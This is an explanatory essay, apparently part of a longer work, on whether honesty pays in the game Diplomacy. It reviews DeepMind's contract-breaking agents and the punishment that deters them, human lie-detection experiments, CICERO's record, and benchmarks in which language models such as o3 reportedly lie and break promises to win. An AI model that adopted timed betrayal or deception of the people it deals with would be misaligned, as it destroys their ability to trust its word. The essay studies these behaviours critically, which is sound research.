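Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of reaching contracts. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace. Neither side may attack the other's units, enter or occupy its supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with it and many times without it, and compares its average chance of winning. If peace would raise Germany's chance from 14% to 16% but lower France's from 15% to 14.5%, only Germany proposes it, so there is no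 contract.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists every order the two agents will give. Each agent may offer one contract to each of the others, and then picks one contract from those it has offered or received. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same contract. An agent that asks for too much will probably lose its partner to another agent with a better offer.

Agents cannot examine every possible contract, so they sample promising orders for each side and simulate the results of combining them. They then score each combination with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies the two sides' gains:

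score = (France's chance − France's chance with no deal) × (Germany's chance − Germany's chance with no deal).

A contract that would leave either side worse off scores zero. Suppose France has a 15% chance of winning without a deal and Germany has a 12% chance, and the simulations produce three candidate contracts.

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Score | Score if Germany could get 14% elsewhere |
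|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 13% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 18% | 15% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| C | 17% | 16% | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

France would offer contract B. But if Germany could raise its chance to 14% by signing with England instead, B would give Germany only one percentage point more, and France would do better to offer C. The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the bargaining between all the players.

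Negotiators won more often than agents that could not communicate, up to 2.49 times as often with full lists of orders and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The advantage grew as more players were able to negotiate. Some of it may come from the shared networks, since Loeb had warned that copies of a program find it easy to agree. Still, these agents gained from agreements, unlike the programs in the 2017 and 2018 negotiation contests, so they had something to lose if others stopped dealing with them.

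### Two agents that break contracts

The honest agents, called Baseline Negotiators, keep every contract and assume that others will too. Kramár and colleagues tested them against two kinds of deviator, which negotiate the same way but choose their orders differently.

A Simple Deviator chooses orders as if it had signed nothing, so it keeps a contract only when the orders it prefers happen to be allowed. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract. It compares the best orders that would break the contract with the best that would keep it, and breaks the contract if that gives it any advantage.

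Suppose France is a Conditional Deviator and has signed a contract with Germany. Keeping it would give France a 17% chance of winning. The contract lists all of Germany's orders, so France knows where every German unit will go. If attacking an undefended centre would raise France's chance to 17.5%, France attacks.

Even Simple Deviators clearly outperformed the honest agents, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as the honest agents did. If one deviator wins three times as often as each of six honest opponents, it wins a third of all games and each opponent wins a ninth.

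The honest agents lost so heavily partly because they never reacted to broken contracts. An agent that lost a centre to a broken contract would sign another with the same player on the next turn. This result is consistent with the argument made by Meta's researchers, which relies on people remembering who lied to them. But it rules out the simplest version of the claim that honesty wins, because a player who keeps every promise and ignores everyone else's broken ones does badly.

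These broken promises are not clearly lies, because a deviator signs first and chooses its orders afterwards.

### Cutting off contact and striking back

Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two possible defences. A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with a player that has broken one with it, for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to reduce that player's chance of winning. From then on it chooses the orders with the highest value of

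own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning.

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to punishment. At zero it would not punish at all, and at very high values it would give up its own chance of winning to lower the deviator's. The researchers used α = 1, so an agent gives equal weight to raising its own chance and lowering the deviator's.

| Honest agents' response to a breach | How Conditional Deviators did against them |
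|---|---|
| None | Won two or three times as often |
| Cut off contact | Had a much smaller advantage, or lost it; could still lead if few agents at the table responded this way |
| Sanction | Won much less often than the sanctioning agents when those were the majority |

When a victim cuts off contact, the deviator loses future contracts with it, which are valuable in these games. Sanctioning also makes the victim an active enemy. In both cases only the victim responds, and players whose own contracts the deviator has kept go on dealing with it. The defences probably worked so well because a Conditional Deviator breaks contracts even for tiny gains, so it would soon have cheated several players and given each a reason to respond.

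Punishment can also lower the punisher's own chance of winning. Suppose France has cheated Germany, and Germany is choosing between two sets of orders. The first would leave Germany with a 16% chance of winning and France with 20%, for a score of −4 (Germany's chance minus France's). The second would leave them with 14% and 15%, for a score of −1. A Sanctioning Agent chooses the second, giving up two percentage points of its own chance to take five from France. The seven players' chances add up to 100%, so the other five gain seven points between them without doing anything.

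Each of those five would therefore like Germany to punish France, and Germany would like one of them to do it instead. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in games with costly sanctions, calls this a second-order dilemma.

### An agent that waits for its moment

Conditional Deviators cheat carelessly, so they don't represent a strategy of well-timed betrayal. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until, on the same turn, the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. After its first breach, it plays as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

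The agent measures the danger of retaliation by looking at the strongest player with whom it has a contract. It takes the smaller of two numbers: that partner's chance of winning after the breach, and the combined chance of everyone except the two of them. Three invented positions show how this works.

| Position after the breach | Deviator | Strongest partner | Other five together | Danger of retaliation |
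|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game | 18% | 16% | 66% | 16 |
| Partner nearly beaten | 60% | 5% | 35% | 5 |
| Two powers dominate | 48% | 48% | 4% | 4 |

In the second position, the partner is too weak to do much harm. In the third, the partner is strong, but it already has strong reason to stop the promise-breaker, its only serious rival, so a broken contract makes it only slightly more hostile. The third position resembles Calhamer's endgame between two allies with 17 centres each.

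The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds in games between one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents, and kept the pair that won most often.

| Result for the best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Full lists of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more often | 1.0% more often |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
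| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won, among those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Rare, late betrayal therefore still gave an advantage despite punishment, but a very small one. If every game has one winner, an agent that wins 1.7% more often than each of six opponents wins about 14.5% of games, instead of an equal 14.3%. Even this small difference is uncertain. The researchers ran over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds, and in that many games luck alone would typically shift the ratio of wins between two equally good agents by more than 1%. They also reported the best pair they found, whose result probably benefited from luck.

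The agent broke contracts only in favourable positions, many of which it might have won anyway, so its high share of wins after a breach does not necessarily mean that breaking contracts gave it a large advantage. If it broke a contract in one game out of twenty, for example, each breach would have had to raise its chance of winning by only about four points to produce an overall gain of 0.2 points.

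Kramár and colleagues were struck by how closely the Learned Deviator's timing matched that of human players who keep their promises until a crucial moment late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards this timing because the game was designed so that betrayal benefits a player when the victim can't respond. The match is less surprising because they built the agent to choose when to start cheating based only on how much it would gain and how strong the victim was, the same two factors in the strategy writers' advice. A program with more freedom might have found a different and perhaps more profitable way to cheat.

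### What the contracts leave out

The experiment made betrayal less attractive than it is among people. Sanctioning Agents detect every breach by comparing the orders with the contract, and they punish the traitor until the game ends. A human victim may accept an excuse, as CICERO's partners did, or may need the traitor's help again.

The games were also long. Even if DeepMind counted retreats and adjustments as separate turns, for five turns a year, 101 turns is about twenty game years. CICERO's league games lasted eight years, so the same agents would probably break more contracts under the league's rules.

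Contracts also last only one turn, so an honest agent that wants to attack next turn can decline to sign for that turn. It gives up surprise but breaks no promise. The extra benefit of cheating is therefore small compared with that of a human stab, where the victim may have left a border empty for years because of a general understanding. These agents show that a player can do well while keeping its promises, but because the promises are so short, their results are little evidence of whether it should stay loyal to an ally.

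Deviators were also handicapped, because they could not talk a victim out of revenge, blame somebody else, or offer a beaten ally second place. They proposed the same contracts as honest agents, whereas a skilled liar would propose one that drew the victim's armies away from the centres the liar meant to take. Ordinary language would have helped honest players too, for example by letting them warn others about a cheat. Kramár and colleagues did not test which side would benefit more.

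The population of Sanctioning Agents was not completely stable. Each agent could gain slightly by breaking a contract at the right moment. If others broke contracts often, it could also gain by no longer punishing them. DeepMind warned in its summary that these incentives could gradually erode cooperation. No agent remembered earlier games, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. They add that people also rely on reputation and courts, and thought such additions might be necessary to keep cooperation stable.

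### Whether agents learn to punish

Kramár and colleagues programmed their agents to punish. Punishment is a much less reliable defence if agents have to learn for themselves that it is worthwhile.

An earlier experiment, in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), gave some reason for optimism. Three learning agents played a game in which they could discard chips, give them to one another, and sign contracts backed by punishment. At first they tied, each getting a third of the reward. Later, pairs learned to sign contracts to give each other chips, and shared the whole reward while the third player got nothing. These agents gave fewer chips than agents whose contracts were binding, probably because partners sometimes broke their word.

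*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that giving agents the ability to punish is often not enough to make them cooperate. In one game, two agents each gain a point for any coin they take, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent two points. When the researchers added a punishment action to several standard learning methods, most of the resulting agents did not learn to use it effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Under one method that rewarded punishment directly, both agents ended up punishing everything and never learned to collect coins.

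The researchers' own method worked better, but they built much more into it. Each agent first trains a network to recognise which of the other's actions hurt it most. A fixed rule then makes it punish those actions in proportion to the harm, and punish less often if the other agent does not improve. The pair earned 24.6 points from the game with the recognition network and 0.01 without it. Removing the part that cut back on useless punishment made almost no difference to the score, although the score leaves out what the agents gave up to punish each other. The difficult part was working out whom to punish and for what, which agents in Kramár and colleagues' games could tell from the contract.

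Tang and colleagues also calculate how large a punishment must be in a simple case. Five players can each put one token into a pot, which triples and is then divided equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own token and so loses 0.4. If the other four each fine a player δ for contributing nothing, it does better to contribute when

4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

In the simulations, every agent cooperated once the fine reached 0.3, even when the punisher lost up to 1.4 by imposing it. Agents free to decide for themselves might well have refused to give up that much.

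A threat can also fail because the victim would rather make peace than carry it out. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) studied this in pairs of learning agents that took turns making modest or demanding proposals, which the other agent could support, let pass or veto. Under the rule they examined, an agent lets demanding proposals pass in normal times but vetoes them during a dispute. The threat to veto was credible only when the chance of another round was between about 22% and 34%. Above that range, an agent in a dispute did better to give in, because letting a proposal pass might restore a valuable relationship.

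The agents still often agreed when one of them could have gained by breaking the rule, because they seldom tried breaking it. A long record of kept agreements is therefore weak evidence that the players would punish a breach. The same reasoning may apply to a Diplomacy victim who needs the traitor's support against a stronger neighbour. A Sanctioning Agent with α = 1 would keep punishing the traitor, but one that aimed only to win might not.

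### Reputation among learning agents

Even when victims don't reliably punish a cheat, it might still suffer if later partners know its record. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to rate their neighbours' behaviour, and these ratings changed the rewards they learned from. They cooperated under a much wider range of payoffs than agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions.

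According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), reputation is hard to learn without such help because agents have to learn two skills at once, rating others and acting on ratings, and neither is useful without the other. The paper also criticises earlier work for building reputation into the reward, which assumes what the experiment is supposed to show. It is also difficult to decide what a reputation should record. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), agents that could choose partners and punish on behalf of others cooperated most when ratings reflected both how an agent played and how it punished. Cooperation did not spread widely when ratings were based only on punishment.

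Language models can read a partner's record without first learning a rating system, but they do not necessarily use it well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. It scaled the results so that 0 meant everyone acted selfishly and 1 meant everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average result |
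|---|---|
| Single game, no history | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partner every round, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 |
| Enforceable contracts with payments | 0.80 |

The researchers proved that each of these arrangements except the single game can in theory support full cooperation, though for the one with only the partner's own record, the proof uses a weaker definition of equilibrium. In practice, records helped much less than a continuing relationship, and more detailed records helped least. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. These results make it less likely that remembering earlier games would make Diplomacy agents more honest, at least for agents like these.

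### Language models as punishers

Language models have also been unreliable at punishing directly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models could pay to penalise others after seeing how much each had contributed to a common fund. They punished larger contributors more, which is the reverse of what would deter selfishness. They also hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12.

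Models differ in how well they use costly punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents decided how much to give one another. When costly punishment was available, Claude agents used it sparingly and scored slightly higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group and never proposed costly punishment between members in 30 runs. They preferred penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose, but Diplomacy has no such authority.

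Seeing a promise broken does not protect a player who keeps trusting whoever broke it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models announce their moves before choosing them. After each round, the models saw who had kept their word and gave one another trust scores, but they had no separate way to penalise a breach. In one game, a Llama agent and four Claude agents were diners splitting a bill equally. The Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the Claude agents said they would, but they then ordered expensive ones. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 points a round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

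*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) found that language models made the same mistake in a variant of Diplomacy that rewards players for disarming. A single aggressive player could exploit the rest. The models disarmed beside hostile neighbours, failed to defend against plausible attacks and didn't organise joint resistance. They kept describing the attacker's intentions as peaceful long after the attacks had begun. Players can't deter betrayal if they can't recognise it, though newer models may defend themselves better.

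## Whether human players detect, punish and remember lies

DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents detected every broken contract. Human players negotiate in private conversations full of hints, conditions and half-promises, so they have to judge for themselves whether someone lied. If they seldom notice lies, or soon forgive them, a liar loses little and an honest player gets nothing in return for passing up profitable attacks.

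### How often people lie, and how often others notice

Only the sender knows whether a message was honest, so Peskov and colleagues had the players in twelve games mark their own lies for the dataset behind *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). They told players that lying means saying something you know is false to try to deceive the listener. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted these lies into types and found that lies about moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages. A sample of 1,000 messages from the same games contained 80 lies in total, so most lies were probably about other things that orders do not directly expose, such as a third player's plans or the state of an alliance.

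Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a study of 24 games between people and CICERO. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, with copies of CICERO in the other seats, and usually ended after fourteen movement turns. The people sent 7,395 messages and marked 318 (4.3%) as lies. The researchers let players count outright falsehoods, broken promises and evasive remarks about alliances as lies.

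People sent one another 2,276 of these messages, including 45 that the senders marked as lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, but these included only five of the 45 lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

Recipients suspected 11% of the lies and 7% of the other messages, though the first figure is uncertain because they caught so few lies. At those rates, people would suspect 7.0% of the messages from a player who never lied and 7.4% of those from a player who lied in one message out of ten. That difference is too small for anyone to tell the two players apart during a single game.

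Players get another chance to detect lies when they see the orders, which can show that someone broke a promise about a move. Even then, they may disagree about whether it was a lie. Experts labelled messages from four of the games by hand, and judged only three of the 75 messages that senders had marked as lies to be deceptive. They also judged 13 messages deceptive that the senders had marked as something other than a lie. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked its answer as truthful, and then moved there. France may have changed its mind, or it may have misled both Germany and the researchers. If experts and senders disagree this much, a victim will struggle to convince a neighbour who has not read the messages.

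### Warning signs before an attack

A player who could sense a betrayal coming would have less need to punish it afterwards. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs in 249 online games containing 145,000 messages.

The researchers identified friendships from the players' orders. Two players were friends if they had supported each other in at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts over three seasons or more, with no gap longer than five seasons. The friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, such as an invasion or support for the other's enemy, and the player who committed the first was the betrayer. They paired each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of its game, that never ended in betrayal. Because the method relies on orders, it identifies betrayals whether or not the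 betrayer lied.

They then compared what the friends wrote before their last act of support. Future betrayers expressed more positive feeling than either their victims or players in lasting friendships. In one game, Germany proposed a joint campaign and Austria replied that it "sounds like a perfect plan", then immediately invaded German territory. Victims used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter". The two sides also sent unequal numbers of messages. As the attack approached, betrayers became more cheerful but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests.

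These signs were weak. A program that used them to tell doomed friendships from lasting ones was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. In these games, 35% of friendships that had lasted two seasons ended. If the program is equally accurate for both kinds, a warning about such a friendship would raise the estimated chance of its ending from 35% to about 42%. A player who attacked after every warning would therefore usually be attacking a loyal ally.

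Niculae and colleagues also say that victims did no better than chance at foreseeing betrayal, but this follows from how they chose their cases. A player who saw an attack coming could withdraw support or strike first. That player would then not be counted as a victim, and might even be counted as a betrayer. The study includes only betrayals that surprised the victim, so it cannot show how many others were foreseen.

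### Whether victims stay angry

In the same 249 games, friends became enemies about five times as readily as enemies became friends. Players who had been at war for two seasons had a 7% chance of making peace, compared with 5% for those at war for more than ten. An attacker should therefore expect a long war. But these figures include wars that began without a betrayal, and players may keep fighting because they are winning or because neither side can safely withdraw. To isolate the effect of a lie, researchers need to compare people who suffer the same harm with and without being lied to.

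In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants, most aged 19 to 22, play a seven-round game. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw these decisions even in rounds when they kept their money.

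Half the participants also received false promises. Before the first round, their partner promised to return $12, and before the second, wrote "I'll really return $12 this time". Before the third round, some participants in both groups received an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, or both.

The table gives the researchers' estimates, in percentage points, of how these messages changed a participant's chance of passing the money. The first row compares participants who received only the false promises with those who received no messages. The other rows show the additional effect of the later promise when it came without an apology.

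| Message | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promises in rounds 1 and 2 | +35 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise to reform, no earlier lie | not yet sent | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise to reform, after the lies | not yet sent | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |

The second false promise worked even though the partner had just broken the first. When the partner later behaved well, participants who had lost money without hearing a lie recovered their trust, but those who had also heard lies never fully did. The lies also made the partner's later promise to reform much less useful. Each group had only 30 to 39 people, so small differences mean little. In round 2, before the partner had promised to reform, the group that would receive that promise was already 13 points more trusting than the group that would receive nothing.

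These estimates allow a rough calculation of whether the second lie would have been profitable for a real partner. It raised the chance of receiving and keeping $18 by 35 percentage points, a gain of $6.30. From round 4, the partner kept $9 whenever the participant passed, so the lost trust would have cost the partner $1.35 in round 4, $2.70 in round 5 and $3.24 in round 6. The total exceeds $6.30 only in round 6, so the lie would have been profitable if the relationship had ended before then.

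The formal condition for keeping a promise depends on future rounds in the same way, but here the reactions were measured. Participants also forgave a loss more readily than a loss combined with a lie, which supports the strategy writers who advise attacking without giving a false assurance first. A betrayed Diplomacy player may be less forgiving than a student who has missed out on a few dollars, or may have lost the armies needed to retaliate.

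An apology alone had no clear effect in this experiment. The apology admitted fault, unlike CICERO's excuse that it had not seen a message in time. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation about an incorrect tax return. An apology earned more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but less when the accusation was dishonesty. Diplomacy players who claim to have written an order wrongly may benefit from both effects, since they deny lying and admit only to carelessness.

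In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), victims of a lie could act on their distrust by refusing an offer. Anonymous pairs played four rounds in which a proposer divided a sum of money and a responder accepted or refused. Refusal left the proposer with nothing and the responder with a small fixed payment. Some responders did not know how much money there was, so the proposer could understate it. After two rounds, the experimenters told some of these responders the true amount, and the same pairs played the last two rounds.

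Suppose a proposer has $47, claims to have $20 and offers $10. The responder accepts, then learns about the lie. In the third round the proposer has $25 and offers $8, and the responder would get $5 for refusing. Refusing costs the responder $3 and the liar $17. Responders did refuse offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from truthful proposers or from liars who had not been exposed.

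So people will pay to punish a lie they know about, but being exposed had little effect on how the proposers behaved afterwards. Punishment may make lying less profitable without making the liar more honest. The experiment also spared responders the hardest parts of punishing someone in Diplomacy, because the experimenters established the truth for them and no third player could take advantage of the quarrel.

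People may also care more about a lie's purpose than about its falsehood. In four studies, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) found that lies meant to help someone could increase trust, including among people who only observed them. In Diplomacy, if Turkey hears that Italy misled Russia to protect Turkey, it may trust Italy more and find it a more attractive ally.

### Whether honesty won CICERO's later games

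CICERO won 20 of the 24 games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, partly because copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, CICERO would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about one time in a hundred, so it was clearly the stronger player. Its advantage varied by country. As Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, but as Italy they were almost level, at 4.1 and 3.9.

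The researchers compared how people and CICERO communicated. Human players marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies, but CICERO could not mark its own. A program looked for stated commitments that did not match the final orders. The researchers also recorded each player's planned orders before the conversation, and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested order they had not already planned.

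| Sender and recipient | Lies the sender admitted | Messages the recipient suspected | Broken promises | Successful suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 5.3% | not measured | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | not measured | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | not measured | not measured | 0.6% | 7.0% |

(The paper gives the first two lie rates as 0.6% and 3.7%, because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. The table divides each by the messages that went to that kind of recipient.)

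CICERO broke promises to people about half as often as they broke promises to one another. Yet people suspected CICERO twice as often as they suspected one another, took its suggestions half as often, and lied to it more than twice as often. CICERO still won, which suggests that it won through tactics rather than by earning trust through honesty.

The comparison of broken promises is rough. Experts who checked the program used to detect them agreed with only about half the breaches it reported, and it missed about three in ten of those they found. It could count a conditional promise as a firm one, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance that mentioned no moves, such as Italy telling Turkey in one game that it was open to working together. The figures therefore suggest that CICERO contradicted itself less about moves, but they do not establish that it was more honest overall.

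Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew from the start that they were playing against a program. They could identify the program fairly well after one turn and got better as the game went on. In a survey, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the programs. Some of the distrust may therefore have been prejudice against a machine or a reaction to confusing messages. An honest human with the same record might have earned more trust than CICERO did.

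The researchers think people lied to CICERO more because they believed it did not hold grudges. If so, this suggests that fear of retaliation restrains lying between people. But people may also have lied to CICERO because it was usually winning, or because they felt less guilty about deceiving a program. The study does not show whether the people who lied most finished with more centres.

A separate experiment tested how much CICERO's messages helped it against copies of itself. In each of 180 games, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in 60 games, sent only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent messages picked at random from old human games in the rest. Neither kind of meaningful message produced significantly more centres than the random ones. The better of the two added an estimated 0.2 centres, while playing France instead of Russia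 added 2.8. Copies of a program may need less conversation to coordinate than people do. Still, if meaningful messages did not help CICERO significantly more than random ones, their honesty cannot have helped it much.

### What successful players write

Li and colleagues studied 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy to find habits that go with success. The site's administrator had chosen games that included several experienced players with good records. A language model labelled each message for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. The researchers compared each player's use of these tactics with the number of centres the player gained or lost that year.

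All eight tactics were correlated with gains. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in players' results. Much of this may reflect how much people wrote, since players who write more use more of every tactic. After the researchers adjusted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still correlated with gains, but reassurance, giving reasons and sharing information about other players were correlated with losses. Apologies were correlated with neither.

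They also compared the winner of each game with a randomly chosen loser when the two held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners used about 20 tactics a year and losers used 12.5. The difference was similar at six centres. At three centres, winners used slightly fewer tactics than losers, but that gap could easily be chance.

Comparing players with equal numbers of centres rules out the explanation that winners talk more simply because they have more units to talk about, but other explanations remain. A player with a reliable ally has more to discuss and better prospects, and a player everyone expects to be attacked next may have nobody to write to. Keen players may write more and also plan their moves more carefully. Reassurance may correlate with losses because players send it when an alliance is already in trouble. The study does not show which of these is a cause and which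 is a result.

It provides even less evidence about honesty, because none of the eight tactics measures whether players are honest. A false promise of support counts as discussing a move, just like a sincere one, and friendly words before a betrayal count as rapport. The betrayers that Niculae and colleagues studied were unusually positive, so some of the rapport that correlates with success may come from people about to attack.

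### Reputation from one game to the next

Honest play should benefit players more in tournaments and clubs than in anonymous games, provided that players develop reputations that accurately reflect who lies.

The evidence that players detect, punish and remember lies in organised Diplomacy is testimony. Siobhan Nolen says that reputation helps to keep elite players honest, and Pulsipher's view of habitual promise-breakers also supports the claim. Sharp's willingness to trust Steve Doubleday again counts against it. All three know the game well, but they don't count lies or compare scores.

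Even if Nolen is right about how elite players behave, a reputation for honesty may not be the reason they win. Strong players may lie less because their tactics give them other ways to succeed. Players known for winning also attract attacks whether or not they tell the truth, which could hide any benefit from being trusted.

The experiments suggest that memories of a lie can last, since Schweitzer and colleagues' participants remained wary after several rounds of good behaviour. However, those participants had seen the broken promises themselves, and players who hear about a lie from somebody else have much less evidence. In the games with CICERO, people suspected 162 of one another's messages, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. If players carried such suspicions into the next tournament, they would mostly spread false accusations, which would hurt honest players as well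 as liars.

An attack is easier to remember accurately than a lie, because everyone sees the orders. But attacks on allies are common. Among the online players that Niculae and colleagues studied, 23% of friendships ended in betrayal even after ten or more seasons of mutual help. Anyone who plays regularly will eventually attack an ally, so one such attack is not evidence that a player is unusually treacherous. A player who lies often but rarely attacks could have a better reputation than one who tells the truth but attacks more.

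Organisers could test the effect of reputation by having the same people play some games under their own names and others anonymously, and recording their lies in both. If reputation works as Nolen describes, players should lie less in the named games, and those who rarely lie should score better there than in the anonymous ones.

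## Whether language models that lie more also win more

Researchers can have a language model write down its plan before it sends a message, whereas a human player's private plans are hard to check. They can also run the same contest dozens of times. In June 2025, the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a series of games in which language models filled all seven seats. Eighteen models took part, and each player could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone, before giving its orders.

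The makers describe OpenAI's o3 as "lying and backstabbing its way to victory" in *ai diplomacy*, a launch page on Product Hunt, a site for new software. They say Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by contrast, refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Every likewise reported that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray.

This seems to support the case for a well-timed betrayal, but a player can betray an ally without lying. o3 could have beaten Claude Opus 4 without any lies if it was more willing to attack or better at choosing moves.

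A chart that circulated in September 2026 reportedly showed that lying rose with skill across most models, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played Diplomacy best without needing to lie. The chart's original source, the number of games and the definition of a lie are unavailable, so these results still need to be confirmed.

### How two judges counted broken promises

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, turned games like Every's into a repeatable test. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. A game ended in the game year 1925 if nobody had won by then.

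The score added the last year a model survived to, the centres it held then and, if it won, the number of years left before 1925. A model that won in 1915 with 18 centres would finish 16 points ahead of one that survived to 1925 with 12. Unlike league scoring, this rule does not divide a fixed total among the players, and it gives some credit for survival alone.

For four of the models, the researchers also tracked promises over eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality, joint attacks and support. When it found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. A second copy then compared this promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to act on it.

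The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These rates can't be compared with the 1.5% for people in CICERO's later games, because that figure was a share of all messages, not of promises.

The overall rates hide a large difference between types of promise. The table combines the researchers' four types into two.

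| Model | Broken promises to leave a player alone | Broken promises to support or attack together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 62% |
| Mistral-Small | 26% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 36% | 63% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit them and broke the most limiting ones. A simpler explanation is that the models forgot their promises. This could produce the same pattern, especially if a model was passive, because a unit that stays where it is keeps a promise not to attack but breaks a promise to help. In early tests, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were to hold.

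### Why a failed order can count as a betrayal

Suppose France sincerely promises to support a German attack on Tyrolia, but names the wrong German army in its order. The system prompts the model to try again, and if the second attempt also fails, the system orders the unit to hold. The second judge then finds no support for Germany and records a broken promise.

The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. If these errors were spread evenly, a sincere promise that needed two correct orders would fail 12% to 26% of the time. Better instructions raised the success rate of Mistral-Small's support orders by 18%, which would have made the model look more trustworthy even if its intentions had not changed.

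A change of plan causes a similar problem. The models negotiated for three rounds before each set of orders. France might offer support in the first round and withdraw it in the third, after Germany refused to do its part. If the judge treated the first message as France's promise, it could count the withdrawal as a betrayal. It could also misjudge a promise for next year, since it checked only the orders that immediately followed.

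Like any count of broken promises, this one also misses lies that contain no promise.

To check the labels, the researchers had three judges, all GPT-4o with different randomness settings, read the same 50 messages. The judges agreed on 84% of them, but would have agreed on about 68% by chance, given how often each label came up. Because all three were the same model, their agreement does not show that a person would have chosen the same labels. In CICERO's later games, experts accepted only about half of the breaches a program had reported.

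Promises to leave a player alone are better evidence, because a model usually has to move a unit to break one. Kimi K2 broke these promises nearly three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models broke promises of support and joint attack at almost the same rate, so the real difference in their reliability may be larger than it appears in the overall figures. This is still uncertain, because each model played only eight games.

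Some experiments count a model as breaking a promise it never chose to make. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced, then let them choose an action in a one-round game. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. According to another model that reviewed their written reasoning, most of the nine usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, which makes comparisons fairer. But a model that ignores an announcement it didn't write is not necessarily willing to deceive.

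### Whether the promise-breakers played better

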